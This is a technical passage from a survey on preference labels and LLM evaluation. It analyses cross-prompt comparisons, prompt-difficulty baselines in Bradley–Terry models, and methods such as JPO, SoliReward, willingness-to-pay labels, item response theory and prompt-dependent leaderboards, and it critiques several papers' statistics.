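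A better argument for giving hard prompts less weight is that their labels carry less information. If the true gap is 0.8, a label contains about 14 times as much information about it when sensitivity is 1 as when it is 0.25. A developer with a fixed budget will therefore learn more by buying labels for prompts that people can judge. Existing labels for hard prompts are still worth keeping, since they can be given less weight in the model.

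Filtering by agreement also distorts the scores. Suppose three annotators judge each pair and a developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts. If 69% of people prefer A, 92% of the remaining verdicts will favour A, and the learned score gap triples from 0.8 to 2.4. The filter keeps 36% of such pairs but only 26% of those where 55% prefer A, so hard prompts become rarer in the training data. The reward model then has to score answers to hard prompts mostly by extrapolating from easy ones, although developers may need it most on the hard prompts.

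A wrong label, a close call and a rule too complex for the model all produce a high training loss, so the loss alone is not enough to decide whether to drop an example. Having careful experts relabel a sample can help to tell these causes apart. If they agree with the original label, the example is worth keeping, at least for a larger model. If they are divided, the share of votes for each response is a better training target than the majority label. If they reverse the label, the developer should correct it and check similar pairs, including those with a low loss, since a network can easily learn a mistake that annotators make consistently.

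## Comparing responses to different prompts

A prompt's baseline cancels when both responses answer that prompt. In a cross-prompt comparison, each response brings its own baseline. If response $y_1$ answers prompt $x_1$ and response $y_2$ answers prompt $x_2$, the Bradley–Terry probability that annotators prefer the first is

$$P\big((x_1, y_1) \succ (x_2, y_2)\big) = \sigma\big([v(x_1, y_1) - v(x_2, y_2)] + [m(x_1) - m(x_2)]\big).$$

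The second bracket can outweigh the first. In the earlier example, the easy prompt has a baseline of +3, the hard prompt has a baseline of −2, and responses A and B have qualities of 1.0 and 0.2. If B, the weaker response, answers the easy prompt, its utility is 3.2. If A answers the hard prompt, its utility is −1.0. The gap is 4.2, so B wins with probability 0.985.

Whether that label is wrong depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to keep only useful texts may reasonably prefer a mediocre correct answer to a good but failed attempt at a proof. But the label will mislead someone who wants to learn which way of answering is better, unless the model accounts for the baselines.

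### Leaving difficulty out of the model

If the model includes $m(x)$, difficulty causes no bias in principle. Cross-prompt labels also provide information about how the prompts' baselines differ, which same-prompt labels lack. In the example, B's answer to the easy prompt beats A's answer to the hard one with log-odds of 4.2, and A beats B on either prompt with log-odds of 0.8, so the baselines must differ by 4.2 + 0.8 = 5.0. With 10,000 prompts, it takes at least 9,999 cross-prompt links to reduce the free constants from one per prompt to one overall.

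Estimating such links can take many labels. The answer to the hard prompt wins only about one comparison in 68, and until it wins one, these labels alone put no upper limit on the baseline difference. Each label also carries about a fifteenth as much information about a utility gap as a label comparing A and B on the same prompt.

Now suppose the model omits the baselines, but they are unrelated to the quality of the responses, for instance because someone paired prompts at random. The baseline difference then acts as extra noise. With Thurstone's model, let the noise in a comparison have standard deviation 1 and let each prompt's baseline vary independently with variance $\sigma_m^2$. A quality gap of $\delta$ gives

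$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1 + 2\sigma_m^2}}\right).$$

With a gap of 1, the better response is preferred with probability 0.84 if baselines don't vary, but only 0.72 if $\sigma_m^2 = 1$. In the second case, an analyst who ignores the baselines will estimate the gap as 0.58. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the responses doesn't change. Even an analyst who knows this factor and corrects for it needs about 2.3 times as many labels to measure the gap as precisely as without baseline variation.

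The order can reverse when the omitted baselines are related to the responses. Suppose that showing the working adds 1 point to an answer on any prompt. Half the prompts are easy and half are hard, with the baselines above. Chatbots show their working in 80% of answers to hard prompts and 20% of answers to easy ones. Random cross-prompt pairs of an answer with working and an answer without it then look like this:

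| Prompt of the answer with working | Prompt of the answer without | Share of pairs | Chance that the working wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | Easy | 64% | 2% |
| Hard | Hard | 16% | 73% |
| Easy | Easy | 16% | 73% |
| Easy | Hard | 4% | 99.8% |

Overall, the answer with working wins 29% of the time, although it would win 73% of same-prompt comparisons. A model whose only input is whether an answer shows its working estimates an effect of −0.92 instead of +1, and more labels of the same kind reduce the uncertainty around that estimate without correcting its sign. A reward model also receives the prompt, so it can learn to separate the effect of showing working from the effect of prompt difficulty, to the extent that its representation of the prompt reflects difficulty.

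### Asking annotators to discount difficulty

Another option is to word the question so that it removes the baseline. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) collected cross-prompt labels from people and from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). They asked ChatGPT which response better answered its own prompt. Both ChatGPT and the human annotators judged responses on accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and the human annotators could also declare a tie.

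If annotators follow this instruction perfectly, they compare $v$ and ignore $m$. More realistically, their judgements may still include some share $\kappa$ of the baseline, so they compare $v + \kappa m$. When they compare A's answer to the hard prompt with B's answer to the easy one, the label depends on $\kappa$ as follows.

| Share of the baseline left in the judgement | Chance that the better answer wins |
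| --- | --- |
| 0 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.16 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 1.5% |

With baselines this far apart, annotators have to discount more than 84% of the difference between them before the better answer gets a majority. To do that, they need to know how good an answer to each prompt could have been, which is hardest for prompts they don't understand.

Bansal and colleagues used summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answers to open-ended requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They paid for 2,000 human comparisons, with two annotators on each.

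| Data and type of comparison | Two people | A person and ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, same prompt | 69% | 63% |
| Summaries, different prompts | 62% | 60% |
| Helpfulness, same prompt | 70.1% | 72% |
| Helpfulness, different prompts | 68.8% | 71% |

The paper's text gives 68% as the average human agreement across prompts, but the two figures in its table average 65.4%. The 7-point drop on summaries is probably real. If the 2,000 comparisons were split evenly across the four conditions, a drop that large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The 1.3-point drop on helpfulness could easily be due to chance.

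People can therefore compare responses to different prompts with only slightly less agreement. This doesn't show whether they discounted difficulty, because two annotators who both favour the response to the easier prompt also agree. With the baselines in the example and no discounting, annotators would agree 97% of the time. The moderate agreement suggests that they either discounted most of the difficulty or saw prompts with fairly close baselines. Bansal and colleagues didn't sort the prompts by difficulty, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

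### Winners that lose to losers

The team also checked how cross-prompt labels related to earlier same-prompt labels. When both responses had won their original comparison, or both had lost it, annotators still picked one over the other 71% of the time. For example, one user asked why a dog without fleas was scratching, and another asked for chili recipes. The dog answer suggested dry skin and a bath, and the chili answer said that it had no experience in cooking. Both had lost their original comparisons, so the same-prompt labels did not distinguish them, but a human annotator preferred the dog answer because it at least answered the question.

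When one response had won its original comparison and the other had lost, annotators failed to prefer the earlier winner in 48% of cases. They preferred the earlier loser in 19% and called a tie in 28% (these sum to 47% because of rounding). Bansal and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that annotators' preferences depend on the context of the comparison.

The 71% and 48% figures seem to combine judgements from people and ChatGPT, since the conclusion refers to "both human and AI annotators". The team asked ChatGPT every question twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded a tie whenever its answer changed. Some of the ties therefore reflect ChatGPT's sensitivity to order rather than a judgement that the two responses were equally good.

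The reversals can also occur without any effect of context, because a response can beat a terrible rival or lose to an excellent one. Suppose all four responses in two pairs have qualities drawn independently from the same distribution, and judges never make mistakes. The winner of the first pair is worse than the loser of the second only if both responses in the first pair are worse than both in the second. This is true of 4 of the 24 possible orders of the four responses, or about 17%.

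Noise raises the share of cross-prompt comparisons that the earlier loser wins. If quality and noise are normally distributed and 75% of labels are correct, that share is 34%. The observed share was about 27%, excluding ties, which is between the noise-free figure and 34%. Fixed qualities and ordinary noise can therefore account for the result, even if annotators ignored difficulty.

### Training a language model on joint preferences

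To train on these labels, Bansal and colleagues extended direct preference optimization, which normally uses the probability of a response given its prompt. Their method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), uses the probability of the prompt and response together. Because $\pi(x, y) = \pi(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, the score that the language model implicitly assigns becomes

$$r(x, y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

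The first term is the usual one. The second is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in same-prompt comparisons and the method reduces to direct preference optimization. In comparisons across prompts, it acts as a baseline. Training can then fit a label without improving any answer, by making the winning response's prompt more probable. The team describes the second term as a correction factor and doesn't measure how much of the fit it accounts for.

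They trained Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on ChatGPT's labels. ChatGPT then compared Mistral's answers to 500 new prompts with the reference answers in each dataset. The table shows average win rates, including those for KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs.

| Training | Summaries (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 43.8 | 57.4 |
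| Direct preference optimization | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO | 72.9 | 75.0 |

JPO had an advantage in these runs because it trained on the same-prompt labels plus a similar number of cross-prompt labels. A further test on summaries removed this advantage by using an equal mix of the two and keeping the total number of labels the same. JPO reached 71.9%, still 4.2 points above direct preference optimization. It reached 71.7% with cross-prompt labels alone, so the model clearly learned something from them about how to answer a given prompt. But ChatGPT both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the scores measure agreement with ChatGPT's preferences, which may differ from people's.

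JPO also beat direct preference optimization by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. For that experiment, the team paired the winning response to one prompt with the losing response to another and assumed that the winner was better, instead of collecting cross-prompt labels. By the calculation above, that assumption would be wrong about one time in six even if every original label were correct.

### A theorem in favour of cross-prompt labels

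Sun and colleagues argue more generally that labels should be more accurate when annotators compare responses to different prompts. Annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in utility, and responses to different prompts tend to differ more than responses to the same prompt.

To make this precise, let $\xi(t)$ be the probability that an annotator correctly picks the response with the higher utility when the gap is $t$. The function starts at or above one half, rises with $t$, and rises more slowly as $t$ grows. The logistic function meets these conditions. The theorem assumes that utilities on every prompt follow a symmetric distribution with one peak, with the same shape but a different centre and spread for each prompt. If developers pick prompts and responses at random, the expected share of correct labels is at least as high across prompts as within them:

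$$\mathbb{E}\,\xi\big(|u(x, y) - u(x, y')|\big) \le \mathbb{E}\,\xi\big(|u(x_1, y_1) - u(x_2, y_2)|\big).$$

The proof has two steps. First, different centres add a constant to the gap between two responses. This moves a symmetric, single-peaked distribution away from zero, which makes large gaps more common and so raises accuracy. Second, suppose the centres are equal but the spreads are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Same-prompt gaps then have spreads of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_1$ and $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_2$, while cross-prompt gaps have a spread of $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$, which is at least the average of the other two. Because $\xi$ flattens out, the wide-spread prompt gains less accuracy than the narrow-spread prompt loses, so average accuracy can't be higher for same-prompt labels than for cross-prompt labels.

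The second step treats the difference between two utilities as having the same shape as each utility. This is true of the normal distribution but not of most others. The conclusion still holds, and for utilities with any distribution. Subtract $\xi(|t|)$ from its limit to get a function $k(t)$ that falls towards zero ever more slowly on each side of its peak. By a criterion of the mathematician George Pólya, such a function is positive definite, which implies that

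$$\mathbb{E}\,k(X - X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y - Y') \ge 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X - Y)$$

for any independent $X$, $X'$ with one distribution and $Y$, $Y'$ with another. Putting $\xi$ back in gives the theorem.

The paper gives example percentages for label accuracy, assuming normally distributed utilities, an annotator of sensitivity $s$, and two responses to one prompt. These percentages are too low. If the utilities have variance $\sigma_x^2$, the difference between two of them has variance $2\sigma_x^2$. The paper's density for label accuracy includes this factor of 2, but its percentages match a calculation that omits it.

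| $s^2\sigma_x^2$ | Correct labels, as printed | Correct labels, recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 88.3% |

The mistake doesn't affect the theorem. The table also shows how large the benefit of comparing across prompts can be. If prompt baselines vary as much as the quality of responses to one prompt, the variance of utility is twice as large across prompts as within one. Starting from the first row, cross-prompt labels would then match the second row, and accuracy would rise from 72.5% to 77.8%.

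### Accurate about what?

A label is accurate in this theorem if the preferred response has the higher total utility, including the baseline. A developer who wants to choose between answers to the same prompt cares only about quality. In the example just given, the preferred response has the higher quality only about 68% of the time in cross-prompt comparisons, compared with 72.5% in same-prompt comparisons. The additional labels that are correct under the theorem's definition mostly reflect one prompt being easier than the other.

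This doesn't make the labels worthless, because a reward model can use the prompt to account for the baseline. What matters is how much each label teaches about the features that distinguish good answers from bad ones. Suppose one such feature, say correctness on a continuous scale, adds 1 point of utility per unit, and two responses differ on it by $d$. A label's information about the feature's weight is

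$$d^2\, p\,(1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. Without a baseline difference, the information is greatest at $d = 2.4$, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Such a label is worth 44 labels on pairs that differ by 0.2. Near-identical responses teach very little, so there is a real benefit in comparing responses that differ more.

A wide gap between two responses helps only if it comes from a relevant feature. If the responses differ by 0.8 on that feature and their prompts' baselines differ by 5 in the other direction, the label carries about a fifteenth of the information it would carry without the baseline difference. The benefit of cross-prompt comparison therefore depends on whether responses vary more across prompts in the relevant features, or mainly in their baselines. Under the theorem, both kinds of variation count as an improvement. The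 theorem is also in tension with the same paper's convergence result, under which comparisons between responses with fairly similar utilities are better.

The theorem also assumes that annotators are as sensitive to a utility gap across prompts as within one. In the example, the accuracy advantage disappears if sensitivity across prompts falls to 71% of its same-prompt level. Human data give some reason to doubt this assumption. If it holds and utilities are normally distributed, two annotators should agree at least as often across prompts as within one. Bansal and colleagues found less agreement across prompts on summaries, though their annotators could also declare ties and had to discount difficulty, which the theorem doesn't cover.

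### What the simulations measured

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt labels in the same simulations that compared Bradley–Terry training with classifiers. The responses came from six language models, and an existing reward model served as the annotator. In the main experiment, the annotator had a sensitivity of 1 and supplied 40,000 labels, comparing either two responses to the same prompt or two responses picked at random from the dataset. Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels did better than those trained on same-prompt labels with both datasets and all three training methods.

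The annotator in this experiment may not score responses to different prompts on a meaningful common scale. Developers usually train reward models on same-prompt comparisons, which determine each prompt's scores only up to an added constant. If the annotator was trained this way, its preference for a recipe over a proof could reflect an accident of training as much as any human preference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's filtering experiment suggests that these constants aren't pure noise, but they are a poor substitute for human judgements across prompts. The simulation can't show that people's cross-prompt labels would be equally useful.

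The cross-prompt labels must have improved the ranking of responses within prompts, at least as the simulated annotator scored them. The test was again to pick the best of 500 responses to one prompt, and knowing which prompts have high baselines does not help with that choice, so baselines alone cannot explain the gains.

A further experiment suggests why. The team generated ten responses to each training prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses, which were similar in quality, and the other pairing the best with the worst. With similar pairs, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt labels improved the results substantially. With best-worst pairs, cross-prompt labels brought little benefit and did no obvious harm. Across all settings, the gain from cross-prompt labels was largest where the two responses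 to each prompt had the closest scores.

This pattern fits the calculation for a single feature. When two responses to a prompt are nearly the same, the label comparing them is close to random, and comparing either one with almost any other response is more informative. Score gaps between randomly sampled responses were about as small as those between the middle-ranked ones, so Sun and colleagues expect the problem to be common in practice.

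But the results also suggest that, if the problem is that both responses are alike, developers could collect more varied responses to each prompt, for example from several language models, and still keep the comparison free of baselines. The best-and-worst dataset shows that same-prompt labels can work well when the responses differ enough, although it isn't available in practice because selecting those responses already requires a reward model. A direct test would have human annotators label varied same-prompt pairs and random cross-prompt pairs at equal cost, then compare how well the resulting reward models choose between responses to the same prompt.

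### Cross-prompt pairs from pass-or-fail labels

Developers can also create cross-prompt pairs without asking anyone to compare responses to different prompts. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did this in *SoliReward* to train reward models for generated video. Annotators watched one video at a time and marked it as a pass or fail on physical plausibility, subject deformity or match with the prompt. The team then paired passing videos with failing ones, from the same prompt or different prompts, and labelled the passing video as better. The training data had 250,000 videos.

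Annotators agreed more often on single judgements than on comparisons. When five annotators labelled a subset both ways, raw agreement was 77% for pass or fail and 55% for comparisons. Chance explains only part of this difference, since a measure that corrects for chance still gave 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A video passes if it meets an absolute standard that makes no allowance for the prompt's difficulty, so videos for harder prompts pass less often. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of videos of a bowl of fruit and videos of gymnasts, and that 90% of the fruit videos pass but only 30% of the gymnast videos do. Pairing passes with fails at random gives the following mixture of pairs.

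| Passing video | Failing video | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit | Gymnast | 66% |
| Gymnast | Gymnast | 22% |
| Fruit | Fruit | 9% |
| Gymnast | Fruit | 3% |

A network that ranked fruit above gymnasts and guessed on all other pairs would get 81% of the pairs right without learning anything about deformed limbs. It would get only 50% right if both images in each pair came from the same prompt. Developers could reduce the problem by weighting the pairs so that each subject wins as often as it loses.

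This shortcut seems to have done little harm, since Lian and colleagues report that cross-prompt pairs performed about as well as same-prompt pairs. Cross-prompt pairs also let the team use prompts that had only one video. The result supports cross-prompt pairing as a way to use more of the data, but it doesn't reproduce the clear advantage in Sun and colleagues' simulations. Comparing across prompts gives the scores a common reference point, and the team also tied the prompts' zero points together by training the network to give equal scores to passing videos, including those from different prompts. They didn't do the same with failing videos, because one failure can be much worse than another.

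Including the tied pairs raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%, and mainly affected later training. When the team used the reward models to train a video generator, the generator scored 0.900 with the ties and 0.869 without them on an automated test of how realistic people look. Lian and colleagues attribute this difference to the ties making the reward model's scores for good videos more similar, which leaves fewer unusually high scores for the generator to exploit.

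### Willingness to pay

Sometimes a developer needs to compare improvements made on different prompts. For example, one version of a chatbot might correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the spelling on two others. The second version wins two same-prompt comparisons and the first wins one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always pick the better version from labels that record only which response won.

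The proof needs only two prompts. Version 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and version 2 gives the better response to the second. Two developers agree on this, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their labels are identical, so any method picks the same version for both developers, and that version is the worse choice for one of them.

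The theorem assumes that labels reveal only the order of two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of people who prefer one response also reveals the size of the gap between them. Whitfill and Slocum reply that this share measures how obvious an improvement is, which can differ from how much it matters. Nearly everyone will prefer the better response whether it fixes a glaring spelling mistake or corrects dangerous medical advice. Most datasets also have only one label per pair, so the share can't be calculated.

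They propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. If $w$ is the amount for replacing $y$ with $y'$ on prompt $x$, the reward model minimizes

$$\big(r(x, y') - r(x, y) - w\big)^2.$$

Money provides a common unit across prompts, but not a common zero point. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all language models identically exactly when

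$$r_1(x, y) = a\, r_2(x, y) + b(x),$$

with a single positive number $a$ for all prompts and a free constant $b(x)$ for each. The baseline is still unidentified, but it isn't needed here, because every version of the chatbot answers the same prompts. The unit does matter, since it determines how much a gain on one prompt counts against a loss on another.

Comparisons across prompts can show that the medical prompt has worse answers than the spelling prompt, but this doesn't directly show which prompt has the larger gap between its good and bad answers. They determine which gap is larger only in special cases. For example, if people rank both spelling answers between the bad medical answer and the good one, the medical gap must be larger.

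Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such valuations, mostly on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. They did not have to pay the amounts they named, and they said that naming an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing a response. To make the annotators' valuations comparable, the researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that all five saw improvements of similar importance on average.

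The most direct test compared two simplified models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and direct preference optimization did so in 83.3%. On the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. The last two figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the annotator was indifferent.

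Results were weaker with a full-size language model. On new pairs, training on amounts favoured the response that people preferred 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for direct preference optimization. Weighting each pair by the stated amount raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed in style, direct preference optimization did better, at 66.7% compared with 55.6%. Training on amounts seems to have shifted the emphasis from small improvements to large ones, as intended, without making the model better at predicting preferences in general. The model's win rate on Arena Hard rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, a large relative gain from a very low level.

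Payments measure how much an improvement matters to the annotator, not how hard the prompt is. An annotator may offer more for a better answer to an easy question about a drug dose than for a better answer to a hard chess puzzle. Payments can also mislead, as ordinary labels can, when annotators don't understand the prompt. Someone who can't see the error in a proof will offer little to have it corrected, and someone who finds the wrong proof more convincing would pay to keep it.

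## When compared systems face different mixes of prompts

The choice of prompts can decide which of two chatbots ranks higher, even if annotators only compare answers to the same prompt and always judge them well. This is because one chatbot may be better at hard prompts and the other at easy ones.

For example, chatbot A might beat chatbot B on 60% of hard prompts and 45% of easy ones. A's overall win rate then depends on the proportion of hard prompts in the sample.

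| Share of hard prompts | A wins overall | A's lead in rating points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 48% | −14 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 80% | 57% | 49 |

The last column uses a common leaderboard scale, on which a system 100 points ahead should win 64% of votes (*RSI Arena*, 2026). The two chatbots are the same in every row, and none of the labels is wrong. Collecting more votes on the same mix of prompts makes the result more precise only for that mix.

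To see why this effect survives same-prompt comparison, write the average utility of system $i$'s answers to prompt $x$ as

$$u_i(x) = m(x) + a_i + g_i(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is the prompt baseline, $a_i$ is the system's general ability and $g_i(x)$ is what this system in particular gains or loses on this prompt. Statisticians call $g_i(x)$ a prompt-by-system interaction. Subtracting B's utility from A's gives

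$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(a_A - a_B + g_A(x) - g_B(x)\big).$$

The baseline cancels, but the interaction cancels only if it is the same for both systems. In the example, the gap between the systems is 0.41 on hard prompts and −0.20 on easy ones.

### Pairs that meet on different prompts

A leaderboard with many systems can also go wrong because it compares some of them indirectly. The standard method, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes for Chatbot Arena, pools all the votes and fits one Bradley–Terry strength per system. If two systems have rarely met, their relative strength comes mostly from their results against other opponents, which works only if those comparisons measure the same thing.

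Add a third chatbot, C, and suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds within each type of prompt.

| | Hard prompts | Easy prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 60% | 45% |
| C beats B | 65% | 45% |
| A beats C | 45% | 50% |

Suppose that C is as good as A on easy prompts and better on hard ones. A is compared with B only on hard prompts, B is compared with C only on easy prompts, and A is never compared with C. A wins 60% of the votes against B, and B wins 55% against C. The pooled fit adds the two gaps and predicts that A would beat C 65% of the time. It ranks the systems A, B, C, although the order on an even mix of prompts is C, A, B.

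The pooled fit reproduces both observed percentages exactly, so checking it against the votes would not reveal the problem. Comparing A and C directly on an even mix of prompts would reveal it, because A would win only 47% of the votes.

*Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) excludes this case by assuming that prompts are independent of which systems are compared. Chatbot Arena should roughly satisfy this assumption at any one time if it draws each pair at random without regard to the prompt. The assumption could still fail over several years, because if coding requests become more common, a system that left the site early will have faced fewer of them than one that joined late.

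Even with random pairing, a pooled model with one strength per system is only an approximation. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that averaging Bradley–Terry probabilities over prompts generally gives win rates that don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. The approximation is good when the gaps are as small as in this example.

### Item response theory

Educational testers have long had to compare candidates who sat different exams. Their methods, known as item response theory, give each question its own difficulty. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose using them for language models. The system is the candidate, the prompt is the question, and the judge is an examiner who may be strict or lenient. When judge $r$ scores a single answer on a scale, their model sets the log-odds of score $k$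 over score $k-1$ to

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = a_i - d_x - \alpha_r - \tau_k,$$

where $d_x$ is the prompt's difficulty, $\alpha_r$ the judge's severity and $\tau_k$ the extra quality needed for the next score. This is the many-facet Rasch model.

Difficulty matters a great deal here because each answer gets its own score. Suppose A answers only hard prompts and passes 50% of them, while B answers only easy prompts and passes 70%. If the hard prompts are 1.5 points more difficult, A's ability is 0.65 points higher than B's despite its lower pass rate. Estimating that 1.5-point difference requires some systems to answer both kinds of prompt.

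Katoch and colleagues' formula for comparisons has no difficulty term:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(a_A - a_B + \gamma + \lambda_{A,r} - \lambda_{B,r}\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a bias towards one position on the page, and $\lambda_{i,r}$ is judge $r$'s partiality to system $i$. The difficulty $d_x$ is the negative of the prompt baseline, so it would cancel.

Some versions of item response theory also give each question a discrimination, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. In a comparison, this becomes the label sensitivity, $s(x)$, which scales the gap between the two systems' abilities but can't change its sign. If a system's win rate shifts from 60% on hard prompts to 45% on easy ones, there must therefore be either an interaction between system and prompt or a bias in the judges that differs between the two kinds of prompt, and votes alone aren't enough to determine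 which.

Katoch and colleagues use both kinds of data by multiplying the likelihood of the comparisons by the likelihood of the single scores, with adjustable weights. Both likelihoods share the ability parameters, but only the single scores provide information about difficulty.

They tested this on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, with GPT-4 instead of people as the judge. The estimated partiality towards systems from GPT-4's own family was 0.41, enough to give such a system 60% of the votes against an equally good rival. They report no confidence interval for this figure. For position bias, they estimate −0.165, with an interval from −0.253 to +0.076. That interval includes zero, although they treat the bias as confirmed. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because an upper limit of −0.076 would centre the interval on the estimate.

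The corrected ranking and the plain Bradley–Terry ranking disagreed on about 10% of pairs of systems. Part of the difference came from uneven allocation of positions rather than prompts. The system claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and llama-13b had the opposite imbalance.

The framework assumes each system has a single ability, which Katoch and colleagues list as a limitation. When each answer is scored on its own, the framework can correct for one system getting harder prompts than another, but it can't represent a system that is better than another on hard prompts and worse on easy ones.

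Votes can also carry some absolute information. Chatbot Arena lets visitors mark both answers as bad, and Frick and colleagues model this option by adding an imaginary bad system with a score of zero:

$$P(\text{both bad} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{u_A(x)} + e^{u_B(x)}}.$$

In the earlier example, two answers have utilities of 4.0 and 3.2 on an easy prompt and −1.0 and −1.8 on a hard one. The formula predicts that 1% of visitors will call both answers bad on the easy prompt and 65% will on the hard one. The baseline no longer cancels, so researchers can estimate it from the votes, as long as visitors hold answers to all prompts to the same standard.

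### Scores that depend on the prompt

If the interaction matters, the natural fix is to let each system's score vary with the prompt. Three recent methods do this, each using different inputs.

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, describe each prompt by a short list of features $x$, such as its length or topic. System $i$'s utility is

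$$\theta_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + x^\top \beta_i,$$

and the probability of a vote follows the Bradley–Terry formula. This amounts to a logistic regression with separate weights for each system. Votes identify only differences between systems, so the method makes the intercepts, and the weights on each feature, sum to zero across systems. A system's score on coding prompts therefore shows how it compares with the other systems on coding, not how good its code is.

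The method also gives a confidence interval for each system's rank. It first puts a confidence interval around the utility gap between each pair of systems, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to contain the true gaps. Then it counts the systems that are clearly better than the one in question and those that are clearly worse. With ten systems, if two are clearly better and five are clearly worse, the possible ranks are 3 to 5.

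Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied it to ten chatbots in a dataset of about 140,000 votes from the Arena site. Each prompt has ten yes-or-no tags. The table shows estimated ranks for prompts with a single tag, with 95% confidence sets in brackets.

| System | Code | Complexity | Creativity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 1 (1–5) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 3 (1–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) |
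| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 5 (1–9) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) |
| Amazon Nova-pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (4–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) |

Differences were clearest for combinations of tags. On complex coding prompts, Qwen-Max ranked second (1–3) and Grok-4 last (10). On creative prompts, Grok-4 ranked first (1) and Qwen-Max ninth (4–10). An overall score would not show this reversal.

The results for complexity, the tag closest to difficulty, are much less clear, because every system had at least four possible ranks. Each set of possible ranks in the table also has a 5% chance of missing the true rank, so a few of the 100 sets for single tags may well be wrong. The method assumes that the effects of tags add up, which matters because real prompts often have several tags, such as a request for brand names that had three.

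Another test used about 55,000 votes to rank five older systems at different prompt lengths. GPT-4-1106 clearly ranked first on prompts of up to about 240 tokens (words or parts of words). Beyond 1,127 tokens, the data and the straight-line model couldn't separate the systems, so each could have had any rank. The systems may still have differed in quality on long prompts.

Wang, Han and colleagues' earlier method turns each prompt into a list of numbers and estimates the systems' scores on it from comparisons on similar prompts, giving the closest ones the most weight. It doesn't assume a straight-line relationship between those numbers and the scores. A "confidence diagram" then places one system above another only if the first is clearly better on every prompt in the chosen domain. If system A is better on hard prompts and system B on easy ones, the diagram should leave them unordered.

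They tested it on multiple-choice questions from four medical subjects, using GPT-4 to judge five systems, with 100 comparisons for each pair they selected. GPT-4o mini did best in all four subjects, and LLaMA-1 was weakest overall. The order of the other three varied by subject, with Alpaca doing well in college biology and GPT-3.5 in medical genetics.

This flexibility requires a lot of data. Wang, Han and colleagues described each question by 16 numbers, and with that many, halving their error bound takes about 1,000 times as many comparisons. In practice, the method has to average over quite different prompts or rely on the scores varying in a simple way.

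Frick and colleagues' method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, uses the text of the prompt as input. They replaced the output layer of a language model with one that returns a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 systems, then trained the model on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. It predicts how well each system will do from the prompt alone, whereas a reward model also needs the system's response.

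On 41,507 held-out votes, Frick and colleagues' model improved on the pooled leaderboard's predictions of preferences by several times as much as the pooled leaderboard improved on guessing. They also built a router, which sends each prompt to the system with the highest predicted score. The best version scored 1,389 points on Chatbot Arena, compared with 1,364 for the strongest single system available to it. A 25-point lead corresponds to winning 54% of votes.

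The router's success is good evidence that systems and prompts interact, because otherwise the same system would be best on every prompt and routing would gain nothing. The router also outscored every single system in its pool on LiveBench, a test with objectively correct answers, so at least some of the variation between prompts comes from the systems and not just from voters' tastes. However, the network returns one number per system without a measure of uncertainty, so its output doesn't show whether a ranking of 130 systems is less reliable on an unusual prompt than on a common one.

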